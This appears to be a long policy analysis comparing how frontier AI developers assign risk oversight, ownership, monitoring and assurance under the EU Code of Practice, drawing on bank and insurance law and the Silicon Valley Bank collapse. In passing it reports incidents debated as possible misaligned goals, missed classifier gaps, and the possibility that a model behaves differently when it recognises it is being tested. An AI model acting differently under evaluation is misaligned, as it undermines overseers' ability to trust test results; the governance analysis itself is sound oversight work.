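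Anthropic's explanation of the incidents affects who should answer for them. Calvin's list, which Mowshowitz reproduces, includes a letter to Congress in which Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The company later walked the letter back. The executive in charge of testing should answer for the incidents if misconfiguration was the whole cause, but the executive in charge of training should too if the models' own tendencies contributed. Someone with no stake in the answer should judge the cause, which is a good reason to have an assurance function.

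Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August, raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is. In a post on 31 August, the company said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Stopping this work reduced risk but slowed the company's research, so it is decent evidence that somebody was acting as a risk owner. It does not show who that was, and it did not change how responsibility is divided.

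A named owner also matters for reporting deadlines. Under Measure 9.3 of the Code, a Signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved. To check whether Anthropic met that deadline, if it applied, the AI Office would need to know when staff first learned of each breach and whom they told.

In the same Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to stop people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. This failure was less dramatic but probably more telling about monitoring. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing it, but a monitor with its own staff, outside the teams that build and run the filters, should have had a good chance of finding the gap much sooner.

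## Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Mistral

Most AI developers have only an ordinary company board above their executives, without a body like OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust. At Google and Microsoft, that board also oversees cloud computing, office software, advertising and other businesses. At Meta and xAI, one dominant owner can make the final decision. Mistral, a much smaller French company, may qualify for the Code's lighter rules. Meta is the only one of the five that has not signed the safety chapter, so Measure 8.1 is only a benchmark for assessing it.

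The table shows how far public documents identify who holds each of the four responsibilities. The entries for Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and the assurance entry for Google, rely on the 2025 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, so they may miss later changes. "Unclear" means there is a candidate who may or may not meet the Code's condition. "Empty" means the company names nobody or makes only a passing reference.

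| Company | Oversight | Ownership | Support and monitoring | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Unclear: a council of executives and directors | Unclear: a forum that approves releases | Unclear: the chairs of a review council | Empty |
| Microsoft | Empty | Filled: designated senior executives | Unclear: the Chief Responsible AI Officer | Unclear: internal audit of uncertain scope |
| Meta | Empty | Unclear: a leadership team | Empty | Empty |
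| xAI | Empty | Unclear: early steps towards naming owners | Empty | Empty |
| Mistral | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

### Google's councils

Google DeepMind, the unit that develops Google's Gemini models, works through several internal bodies. Its Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026). The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and projects against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams involved. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* names its chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice president. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, leads a separate AGI Safety Council. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.)

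Approving releases is a risk owner's decision, so the forum comes closest to being the risk owner. But the Code asks for named executives, and when a forum approves a release that goes wrong, each member can blame the others. Google could solve this by naming one executive to make the decision and having the forum advise.

Ibrahim and King are the best candidates for the monitoring role, provided that at least one of them counts as a top executive and has no responsibility for research or products. However, their council's brief fits the role poorly, because the AI Principles cover far more than systemic risk and "advising and partnering" with teams sounds more like support than checking. Legg is a scientist, so his council probably belongs on the research side.

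Oversight is the hardest responsibility to assign. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, its parent company. It is useful that directors on the council can question the managers directly, but the council is hardly independent of the executives who sit on it. Alphabet's audit committee is the obvious alternative, but in a group of that size such a committee also has to deal with accounts, lawsuits and regulators, all of which have financial consequences. A risk that has not yet cost the company anything can easily slip to the end of the agenda. Alphabet can afford a separate committee, which would have more time.

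Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, has a section on governance, whereas the previous version referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) judges the update an improvement overall, but calls the governance section thin and finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

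In the autumn, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised to launch the Gemini 4 Argon model "as soon as we can and as safely as we can", according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*. Speed and safety sometimes conflict, and Measure 8.1 calls for an executive whose job depends only on safety to take part in such decisions.

### Microsoft's existing machinery

Microsoft has the best-documented risk ownership of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied. Its framework gives designated senior executives authority over risk, which earned it 75% for risk ownership. Microsoft also scored highest on internal audit, with 50%, because its framework falls under the company's normal governance procedures, "including independent internal audit". It is unclear whether the auditors examine how well Microsoft controls AI risks or only whether staff followed the procedure.

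Established listed companies have an advantage here because they already have auditors and reporting lines to the board, while a start-up has to build both. In its 2025 document, Microsoft did not clearly connect these to systemic risk. It mentioned a Chief Responsible AI Officer without defining the job and said little or nothing about its board. If that officer is senior enough and runs no research or product, Microsoft could fill the monitoring role by adding a paragraph that assigns it to them. Filling the oversight role would require a board decision.

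### Meta, xAI and their owners

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive, and shares with extra voting rights give him a majority of the votes. Directors can normally restrain a chief executive because they can dismiss him, but if Meta's directors dismissed Zuckerberg, he could use his votes to replace them. A risk committee at Meta could therefore question and delay his decisions, but it could not prevail over him in a serious dispute.

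Measure 8.1 does not address this problem, because its oversight condition concerns where the committee sits and does not cover who elects the members. A committee of Meta directors with no jobs or contracts at the company could meet the condition, even though Zuckerberg's votes would have elected every one of them.

A dominant owner who takes a danger seriously can cancel a launch without persuading investors, whereas OpenAI's directors found in 2023 that investors and staff could undo their decision. But the choice to cancel then depends on the owner's judgement, and the main reason to separate the four responsibilities is that anyone's judgement can fail.

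Version 1.1 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from July 2025, has fairly clear rules on when a model may go ahead. Meta commits to stop development if it cannot reduce a risk enough, but only where the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Whether a model does so is often debatable, and the people who want to launch it would decide. The framework mentions a leadership team and says that Meta consults outside experts "where relevant". Stelling and colleagues gave Meta no credit for an executive risk officer or internal audit.

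xAI is now part of SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk runs. This creates a puzzle under the Code, because a Signatory has to decide which board counts as its management body. A subsidiary's board would answer to SpaceX, while the SpaceX board has rockets and satellites to think about as well. xAI's August 2025 framework does not settle who oversees risk. It got 25% for risk ownership and nothing for regular reports on risk to senior management or the board. For assurance, xAI promised to review its own adherence to the document.

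An oversight body might have asked why xAI dropped the capability thresholds from its framework in 2025. The February draft set specific thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded them in cyber evaluations, and the final framework in August no longer contained them. Stelling and colleagues report this sequence but cannot tell why xAI made the change. There may have been a good reason, for instance that the thresholds were badly designed. As a Signatory, xAI now has to explain each update of its Framework in a changelog, so the AI Office would at least see a reason, although Musk could still be the only person who approved the change.

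### Mistral and the lighter rules

Mistral promised at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 to publish a safety framework, but had not done so when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve policies, none of them Mistral's. As a Signatory, Mistral must give the AI Office a Framework if it has a systemic-risk model, but the public may never see it. The Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, does not require a Signatory to publish even a summary if all its models are "similarly safe or safer" than suitable reference models. Mistral may be able to argue that its models meet this condition as long as they trail the leading ones.

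Mistral's size decides which version of Measure 8.1 applies. Besides the limit on staff, a small mid-cap has to stay within €150 million in turnover or €129 million in total assets. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in 2025, so it almost certainly exceeds the asset limit and would have to qualify on turnover. With paying customers and that much money to spend on growth, it may not stay within the turnover limit for long.

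As long as it qualifies, Mistral can use the lighter versions of three of the four conditions, but it would still have to name the executives who run research and product as risk owners.

Mistral is a *société par actions simplifiée*, a French form of company that legally needs only a president and sets the rest of its governance in its articles of association. The Code's "supervisory function" therefore exists at Mistral only as far as those articles create it. Investors usually insist on a board, but the articles would have to give it real power to question the president. Mistral would also be wise to plan for the full conditions, because building an audit function takes longer than outgrowing an exemption.

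### How the twelve-company study worked

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, sorted their 65 criteria into four equally weighted parts: identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks. They gave each company one of seven scores on each criterion, from 0% (no mention) to 100%. Firm promises scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". One researcher made the initial governance scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

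The median score for risk governance was 20%. Anthropic came first with 49% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, last with 7%. Microsoft got 25%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. No company had a central function that coordinated all its management of AI risk. The chipmaker Nvidia came closest, with teams that have the authority to intervene. Eight companies scored zero on executive risk officers, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Only G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, had a committee of managers dedicated to risk.

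The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any competitor on every point. For governance, it would score 75%, which is 55 points above the median and the largest such gap in the study. They suggest that companies could adopt good governance from banking, aviation or nuclear power, whereas measuring the risks of advanced AI may require methods that nobody has invented yet. This weakens one possible excuse for neglecting Commitment 8, that nobody knows how to set up structures such as a risk committee.

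G42 came second with a total of 38%, ahead of OpenAI. The researchers disclose that their own organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework. That help makes the framework more likely to cover what the researchers look for, though it does not make the score wrong.

### What scores for documents can show

Google shows the method's limits most clearly, because its councils appear on its website and the researchers counted only what was in the framework. Their choice is defensible, since a framework is a formal commitment and a company can quietly edit a web page.

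AI Lab Watch, a website that rates developers on their overall safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while the framework study gave them 20% and 21%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rating counts. Broader ratings include safety research and published reports on individual models, where Google does better, while Meta's framework contains firmer commitments.

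A company's documents can also make its practices look better than they are. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. The researchers did not assess quality either, so a company could score well for hiring an outside auditor who lacks the expertise or independence to find problems.

Small differences between totals mean very little, because two careful readers could disagree on whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. xAI's one-point lead over Meta is therefore not good evidence that it governs risk better. Zeros are more informative, because they show that a company's framework lacks a commitment to something as basic as an internal audit of AI risk, and a company that had such an audit would have little reason to hide it.

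A low score does not prove that a company has breached the Code. The criteria overlap with some of the Code's provisions, but the researchers did not design them to test compliance, and the AI Office receives fuller documents than the public does. A high score can also mislead: Anthropic got 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, although the researchers could not tell whether the officer owns the risk or monitors it.

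Stelling's team kept its method fixed so that it could repeat the scoring, but no 2026 re-scoring seems to have appeared. The results therefore predate both Anthropic's February rewrite of its policy and Google's new governance section. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) is closer to the Code, because it compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with Measures 8.1 and 8.2. It also lists DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, none of which had published a framework when Stelling's team did its scoring.

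### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Its terms match those of the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that the Cato Institute described, so the two are probably the same promise. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch but did not sign. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg helped draft the text, according to Asianet Newsable, which cites Semafor and Politico.

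The accord has no legal force and sets no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed on some when they met officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they promised to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the same date.

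Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's controls, internal team, auditor and board committee, which overlap only partly with the Code.

| Responsibility | Measure 8.1, for the presumption | The accord |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board's supervisory side, or a suitable independent body | An independent board committee that receives reports and ensures that the company fixes problems |
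| Ownership | The executives who run research and product | Nobody in particular |
| Support and monitoring | A top executive who does not run research or product | An internal team, which may sit anywhere in the company |
| Assurance | Internal audit or an equivalent, with outside help as appropriate | An independent external auditor or evaluator |

The lack of a named owner matters most in a crisis. If a model breaks into another company's systems, the accord requires somebody to fix the problem but does not identify the executive who should have prevented it. The internal team both checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any faults, so it may end up judging its own repairs.

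The accord requires an outside auditor but gives that auditor a narrower task than the Code does. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", while the Code's assurance is about whether they are adequate. If a company intends its filter to block half of all requests for help with dangerous pathogens, and it does, an auditor could truthfully report that the filter operates as intended, even though the other half get through.

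The accord does not define independence, which Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls a critical gap. An auditor might have helped design the controls under review, or might agree to a scope so narrow it leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may provide it, but her objection is sound. The companies also have not agreed on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. State law may settle some of this, because California has created a process for validating AI auditors and Illinois requires safety audits.

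The companies intend to write their own standards at regular meetings, which Crowell & Moring warns could raise antitrust problems. The meetings could also shape what counts as accepted best practice under the Code. If Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agree in Washington on what makes a good audit, any of them could cite that agreement to EU regulators.

The board committee would be the biggest change for Meta and xAI, because their 2025 frameworks contained almost nothing on oversight by directors. With such a committee, Meta could come closer to the Code's condition on oversight than some companies that signed the Code. Microsoft, by contrast, has accepted Measure 8.1, which offers a presumption of compliance in return for a committee but does not require one, and has stayed out of the accord that does require one.

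## How bank and insurance law keeps control functions independent

An AI developer can meet every condition in Measure 8.1 and still dismiss its chief risk officer after she objects to a launch. EU legislators closed that gap for banks after the 2008 financial crisis, and insurers work under a looser version of the same rules. Both sets of rules protect the heads of key functions, which at a bank are mainly risk management, compliance (checking that the company follows the law) and internal audit. Insurers also have an actuarial function, which checks whether the company has set aside enough money for future claims.

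### Banks

The main law for banks is the Capital Requirements Directive of 2013. A 2024 amendment strengthened its governance rules, and member states had to apply most of the changes from January 2026. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, also issues guidelines that are not legally binding but that banks must make every effort to follow. According to A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Publishes Final Revised Guidelines On Internal Governance* (2026), the EBA has finished new guidelines to replace the 2021 version, and they apply from two months after publication in all EU languages.

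Under Article 76(3) of the directive, a significant bank must have a risk committee made up only of directors who have no executive job at the bank and know enough to understand and monitor its risk strategy. The Code's condition on oversight also calls for a specific committee or an independent body, but does not require any member to understand how models work.

Article 76 also requires a risk function that is independent of the business and has enough authority, resources and access to the board. Its head must be a senior manager who can go directly to the supervisory side of the board, without the chief executive's permission. The bank may not remove that person without the supervisory side's prior approval. The 2024 amendment extended this protection to the heads of compliance and internal audit, as the EBA's guidelines had already recommended.

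The 2021 guidelines turn "independent" into four tests:

- control staff do no operational work in the areas they check;
- their unit is separate from those areas;
- the head of the unit does not report to the person who manages those areas;
- their pay does not depend on how those areas perform.

Many AI developers would struggle to meet the third test. The Code bars the person who monitors risk from also running research, but it does not expressly bar them from reporting to the person who does. OpenAI's head of safety may report to its vice president of research and safety, an arrangement that a bank could not use for its risk function.

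The guidelines also say that the head of risk should be able to challenge decisions by managers and the board, and that the bank should record the reasons for an objection. A bank may let the head of risk veto decisions made below board level, but then it has to define the veto's scope and explain how managers can appeal. An AI developer could adopt this almost unchanged. The chief risk officer could block a release, the head of product could appeal to the risk committee, and the minutes would record the outcome and the reasons for it.

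Banks may not combine internal audit with another control function. A small bank may give risk management and compliance to one senior person who has other duties, provided these do not conflict.

Under Article 92(2), a bank must reward control staff for meeting the objectives of their own function, regardless of how the business they check performs. The remuneration committee, or the supervisory side of the board if there is none, directly oversees the pay of the most senior risk and compliance officers. Some conflicts of interest remain, because Article 94(1) generally requires banks to pay at least half of senior staff's bonuses in shares or similar instruments. A bank's chief risk officer may therefore still gain when the share price rises, though much less than an early employee of an AI company whose shares have multiplied in value.

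A bank must itself check that the holders of key functions are honest and competent. The supervisor also assesses the heads of control functions and the chief financial officer at large institutions, under Article 91a. The Brussels Times' *EU regulators tighten scrutiny on top financial leaders* describes draft rules on the paperwork, including questionnaires, CVs and the bank's own assessment of the candidate. In some cases a bank would send this material before the appointment, even if the formal assessment comes afterwards.

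Since the 2024 amendment, Article 88(3) has also required a written statement of duties for each executive, senior manager and key function holder, and a map showing how those duties fit together (EBA, 2025). Under the final guidelines, the map must let the bank find any activity that nobody covers. According to A&O Shearman, the EBA cut back its draft after complaints that it was too prescriptive, and expects the cost to be limited because banks already hold the information. A statement of one person's duties does not release the other executives from their collective responsibility, so a bank's chief executive cannot shift all responsibility to the chief risk officer.

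The same guidelines support reading the Code's "executive function" broadly, to include senior executives who are not directors. In the final guidelines, a bank's management function includes anyone who effectively directs the business, director or not. Bank law does not govern the Code, which has its own glossary, but it shows that the broader reading is normal in EU law. Even on that reading, it would be doubtful whether the executive function includes a vice president who writes the safety rules but can be overruled by every other executive.

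American AI companies could also learn from the rules for branches of non-EU banks. At least two suitable people based in the branch's member state must effectively direct its business, and supervisors can require the larger branches to have a local management committee. The AI Act only requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who need not direct its business.

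### Insurers

The main insurance law is Solvency II, a 2009 directive supplemented by a 2015 delegated regulation. The directive requires four key functions: risk management (Article 44), compliance (Article 46), internal audit (Article 47) and actuarial (Article 48). A reform that takes effect in January 2027 keeps all four.

Article 268 of the delegated regulation has the most useful rule for AI developers. People in key functions must be free from influences that could compromise their work, and must report major problems promptly to the board. They can speak to any employee on their own initiative and have unrestricted access to the information they need. Measure 8.2 of the Code lists "access to information and knowledge" as a resource that the company allocates, whereas under the insurance rule the auditor or risk manager has access by right. OpenAI's outside assessors from Apollo Research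 have no comparable right and must involve the company before certain conversations with staff.

Article 271 of the delegated regulation bars internal auditors from the other key functions, with an exception for insurers whose size and risks justify it. Under Article 275, the bonuses of control staff may not depend on the results of the units they check. Article 42 of the directive requires people who run an insurer or hold a key function to be "fit and proper", meaning competent and of good character. When one of these people is replaced, the insurer must notify the supervisor and send enough information to assess the successor.

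Solvency II is weaker than bank law in two respects. It doesn't require a separate risk committee, and it doesn't require the supervisory side of the board to consent before the company removes its head of risk.

### The protections side by side

The table compares the head of the risk function at a bank and an insurer with the nearest equivalent in the Code, the executive responsible for support and monitoring.

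| Question | Banks | Insurers | Measure 8.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | The bank, under a documented process | The insurer | The company, with no rule on which organ |
| Who may remove? | Nobody, unless the supervisory side of the board agrees first (Article 76) | The insurer, which must notify the supervisor of the change (Article 42) | No rule |
| To whom does the function report? | The board, with direct access to its supervisory side (Article 76) | The board (Article 268 of the delegated regulation) | No rule for the monitor; whoever provides assurance reports to the supervisory side or an independent body |
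| Who approves the person? | The bank, and at large institutions the supervisor too (Article 91a) | The insurer, with information to the supervisor (Article 42) | Nobody outside the company |
| What can the supervisor do about bad governance? | Order improvements, require more capital, and fine up to 10% of turnover (Articles 104, 104a and 67) | Order improvements and, in serious cases, require more capital (Articles 41 and 37) | Ask for documents and withhold credit for following the Code; fines need a breach of the AI Act itself |

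Capital requirements make the difference in the last row larger than it looks. Banks fund themselves partly with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Shareholders expect a higher return than lenders do, so a bank that must hold more capital usually earns less for them. A supervisor who thinks the risk function is weak can therefore impose a financial cost on the bank before any harm occurs, by requiring more capital. This happens through a regular review, which A&O Shearman's *EBA final revised guidelines on SREP and supervisory stress testing* (2026) describes as combining the findings of all supervisory work into one assessment of the bank. The AI Office has no comparable way to impose a financial cost on a developer for poor governance.

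### What the Code leaves out

Tarnholm, the invented AI developer, now has a chief risk officer. Suppose she tells the chief executive that a launch should wait because an important test is incomplete, and he wants to replace her.

If Tarnholm were a bank, the chief executive would have to persuade the outside directors before removing her, and they could hear her account directly. At a significant bank, the EBA also expects the supervisor to be told promptly of the removal and the main reasons for it. If the bank were large, the supervisor would assess her successor. If Tarnholm were an insurer, the chief executive might be able to dismiss her on his own, but the supervisor would learn of the change and could object to an unsuitable replacement.

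Under the Code, the chief executive can dismiss her and give her post to a loyal deputy within days. Tarnholm keeps the presumption as long as the deputy is a top executive who does not run research or product. If its Framework refers to "the chief risk officer" without a name, Tarnholm does not need to update it, and the AI Office may not learn of the change.

The Code's most important omission is therefore protection against removal. Its example about retaliation would help the monitor only if she had given information to the authorities, and she has only spoken to her boss. The second omission is direct access for the monitor to the supervisory side of the board. Measure 8.1 gives assurance a line to the board, but an auditor usually examines a process months later, while the monitor knows about the incomplete test now.

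The Code also has no binding rule on pay or competence. Incentives appear only among the optional signs of a healthy culture in Measure 8.3, so a company can tie the chief risk officer's bonus to revenue from new models and still satisfy Measure 8.1. The Code also doesn't require anyone to check that the officer can understand an evaluation.

Tarnholm can fix most of this by itself. Its board could pass a short resolution that only the outside directors may remove the chief risk officer or cut her pay, that she meets them without executives present at every quarterly meeting, and that they approve her successor. But the board could repeal the resolution in a crisis, whereas a bank's directors cannot vote to suspend Article 76.

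Requiring board consent does not prevent every way of weakening a control function. A chief executive can leave the chief risk officer in post but shrink her team and stop inviting her to meetings until she resigns. The directive's requirement that control functions have sufficient resources and authority is aimed at this, but it is much harder to enforce than a rule requiring a board vote.

### Silicon Valley Bank without a chief risk officer

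Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology start-ups, collapsed on 10 March 2023. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had supervised the bank and its parent company. That April, the Federal Reserve published a review led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, which criticised both the bank and the Federal Reserve's own supervision.

The bank failed after losses on its bonds led to a run on its deposits. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, as customers deposited enormous sums during the technology boom. It put much of the money into long-term bonds that paid low fixed rates. When interest rates rose in 2022, those bonds lost value because new bonds paid more. Meanwhile, customers needed their deposits back. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of about $1.8 billion, and customers withdrew more than $40 billion the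 next day.

US rules required the bank's parent to have a chief risk officer who reported both to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. The officer stepped down in April 2022, and the post stayed vacant until the end of December, while the bonds were losing value.

The bank had bought most of the bonds before the vacancy began, so the vacancy alone does not explain the collapse. According to the review, the bank had also breached its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, when it had a chief risk officer. Its response to another breach in April 2022 is more revealing. It changed a model to assume that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer, which lowered the measured risk even though the bank held the same bonds and deposits. It also removed hedges that would have paid out as rates rose.

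An independent risk officer is supposed to refuse a change like that unless the evidence supports it. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a team redefining a danger threshold after finding that its model had crossed it. A chief risk officer might have failed to prevent the change, since previous ones had tolerated the breaches, but during the vacancy nobody of that rank was responsible for arguing against it.

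The review found that the board did not receive adequate information about risks or hold managers to account. Through 2022, senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns and included no measure of risk. In May 2022, supervisors criticised the board's oversight, the risk management programme and internal audit. In the Code's terms, oversight, monitoring and assurance were all weak at the same time, so none could make up for the others.

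EU bank law would have helped only partly. The company would have needed the board's consent to remove its chief risk officer, but that rule does not apply when both sides agree on a departure, and a board that is not worried will easily consent. The rule also sets no deadline for finding a successor. A Signatory whose monitor leaves would probably lose the Code's presumption until somebody took over, because the presumption requires the responsibility to be assigned to an executive. A company can avoid this gap by naming a deputy in advance to take over the same day with the same access to the board.

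### Do strong risk functions reduce losses?

The best-known study is *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), by Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli. It uses hand-collected data on 74 of the largest listed US bank groups to build an index of how strong and independent each group's risk function was. The index reflects, among other things, whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether the officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

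During the financial crisis, banks with a higher index beforehand had fewer bad loans, better profits and share returns, and lower tail risk. The researchers measured tail risk by how far a bank's shares fell on the worst trading days of the year. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examines reporting lines in a sample of several hundred US banks. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had smaller share price losses and better returns on equity in 2007 and 2008 than those where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Standard measures of good governance, such as the share of independent directors, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance. This is the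 most direct evidence that the Code should address the monitor's reporting line to the board.

Neither study establishes cause and effect. A cautious board may both avoid risky loans and hire a powerful risk officer, so the officer could be a result of the bank's caution rather than its cause. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes differences that stay constant, such as a conservative tradition. They also used a statistical method that allows for past risk to influence the present strength of the risk function. But if a bank appoints a careful new chief executive who both strengthens the risk function and sells risky assets, the risk function would still appear to have caused the fall in risk. Aebi and colleagues had only one crisis to study, so they could do less to rule out such explanations.

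A third study, *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), points the other way. The sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin examined 157 large US banks between 1995 and 2010 and found that banks with chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new, complex derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets) that later caused heavy losses. They suggest this happened because the new officers saw their job as maximising returns for a given level of risk, and because trading managers policed themselves less once somebody else was in charge of risk.

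The studies can be partly reconciled. Pernell and colleagues studied what happened when banks created the post of chief risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing its holder had. A chief risk officer with little power may well be worse than none, because everyone else becomes less careful. That should worry the AI Office, since a company can satisfy the Code's condition on monitoring with an executive whom nobody has to listen to.

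The measures also fit AI poorly. Share prices reflect losses that fall on a bank's owners. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the harm falls on people who own no shares in the developer, so its investors have less reason to reward a strong risk function. The bank studies suggest that powerful risk officers can restrain a business, but they do not show whether AI companies would give their risk officers that power without a legal duty.

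### Later failures and the supervisor's access

One objection to copying these rules is that banks governed by them still failed. Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank supervised directly by the European Central Bank, collapsed in June 2017, more than three years after the directive's governance rules took effect. Credit Suisse, which was subject to comparable Swiss rules, lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 when Archegos, an investment firm it had financed, defaulted. An inquiry commissioned by the bank found that Archegos had repeatedly exceeded its risk limits and that neither the business nor the risk staff had acted urgently enough. A rival had to rescue Credit Suisse in 2023.

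These cases show that independence allows people to object but doesn't ensure that they will. Because the cases are all failed banks, they can't show how many failures the rules prevented. The studies above are better evidence on that question, and on balance they favour powerful risk functions. Credit Suisse is more useful for showing what else a risk function needs, including experienced staff and a culture in which a breached limit leads to action. The Financial Stability Board's guidance deals with that kind of culture.

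A related doubt is whether the bank model suits the kind of risk AI developers face. Anyone with the right data could calculate Silicon Valley Bank's exposure to interest rates. An AI developer's risks look more like what banks call non-financial risk, such as failures of technology or conduct, which often harm customers before they affect the accounts. Banks manage these risks less well. *Non-Financial Risk* (2026), published by FMSB, a standards body run by market participants, reports after discussions with practitioners that responsibility often remains split across the three lines, with nobody in charge from start to finish. Firms add controls after each incident and get more reports without much more insight, and pay still often favours financial results.

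FMSB recommends that the people closest to the decisions that create a risk should own it, with expert challenge from the second line. Measure 8.1 of the Code makes the heads of research and product the owners for the same reason. FMSB's recommendation supports that choice, but it rests on practitioners' opinions, which are weaker evidence than a study with data.

The objection about access is stronger. The European Central Bank has a dedicated team for each large bank it supervises, which receives regular data, meets managers through the year and can send inspectors. This helps a bank's chief risk officer even when the supervisor does nothing, because she can tell the chief executive that the supervisor will ask about a decision. The AI Office has one small safety staff for all developers and has barely begun to use its powers, so a chief risk officer at Tarnholm can hardly use the same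 argument.

Supervisors' access did not save Silicon Valley Bank. They had found many of its problems, and when it failed it had 31 open supervisory findings on safety and soundness, about three times the average for similar banks. The review concluded that the supervisors had not fully appreciated how serious the problems were and had not acted forcefully enough on those they found. Access is therefore not sufficient, but an authority with neither access nor experience is unlikely to do better.

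Some bank protections need very little supervision. Outside directors can withhold consent to a dismissal without any help from EU regulators. Requiring companies to tell the AI Office when they replace their monitor or head of assurance would also create very little work. If 15 developers each had two such posts and replaced the holders every three years, the AI Office would receive ten notices a year. Officials could use the notices to decide which companies to examine first, such as one whose second chief risk officer in twelve months had left shortly before a launch.

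Fitness checks would be harder to apply to AI companies. Bank supervisors can compare a candidate with hundreds of other risk officers, but there are hardly any AI risk officers, and the AI Office would have to use some of its few experts to conduct interviews. American companies would also resist giving the Commission a say in who runs their safety work. If the Commission borrows from bank law when it next revises the Code, the most practical protections to start with would be consent to removal, direct access to the board and notice of departures.

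## Internal audit in an AI company

Tarnholm's risk committee now hears from a chief risk officer who runs neither research nor product. Its members still have jobs elsewhere, and they depend on what executives choose to tell them. Internal auditors are meant to tell such a committee how far it can trust what executives report. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that AI developers should adopt internal audit from banks and listed companies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) works out what it might look like, partly to help companies carry out Commitment 8.

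### What an auditor adds to a safety team

A safety team tests models, builds safeguards and estimates how dangerous a model is. An internal auditor examines whether the team's methods are good enough. In Schuett's example, the chief risk officer tells the board how high the risk is, and the head of internal audit may then tell the board that "their method for evaluating risks is flawed".

Schuett uses "internal audit" to mean the third line of the three lines model, although many people use the term for any check by a company's own staff. Researchers whose job is to attack their own company's models are therefore not internal auditors in this sense.

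Suppose Tarnholm's evaluators report that a new model cannot help a novice make a pathogen. Schuett gives several reasons why such a result may mislead. The company may not have tested the relevant ability, or a laboratory test may predict little about real use. Evaluators who also built the model have reason to play down bad news. The model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

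An auditor could ask who chose the test, compare Tarnholm's list of tests with those of other developers, and sit in on the meeting where staff interpret the results, without necessarily repeating the test. The chief risk officer should ask such questions too, but the auditor also examines her work, and she is unlikely to tell the committee about weaknesses she has missed in her own methods.

### What the profession means by independence

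The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global association, publishes standards that many companies follow voluntarily. The standards treat independence as freedom from conditions that would bias the audit function's work. In practice, the head of internal audit reports to the board, which approves the audit plan and authorises that person's appointment and removal. EU law similarly protects heads of audit at banks from removal.

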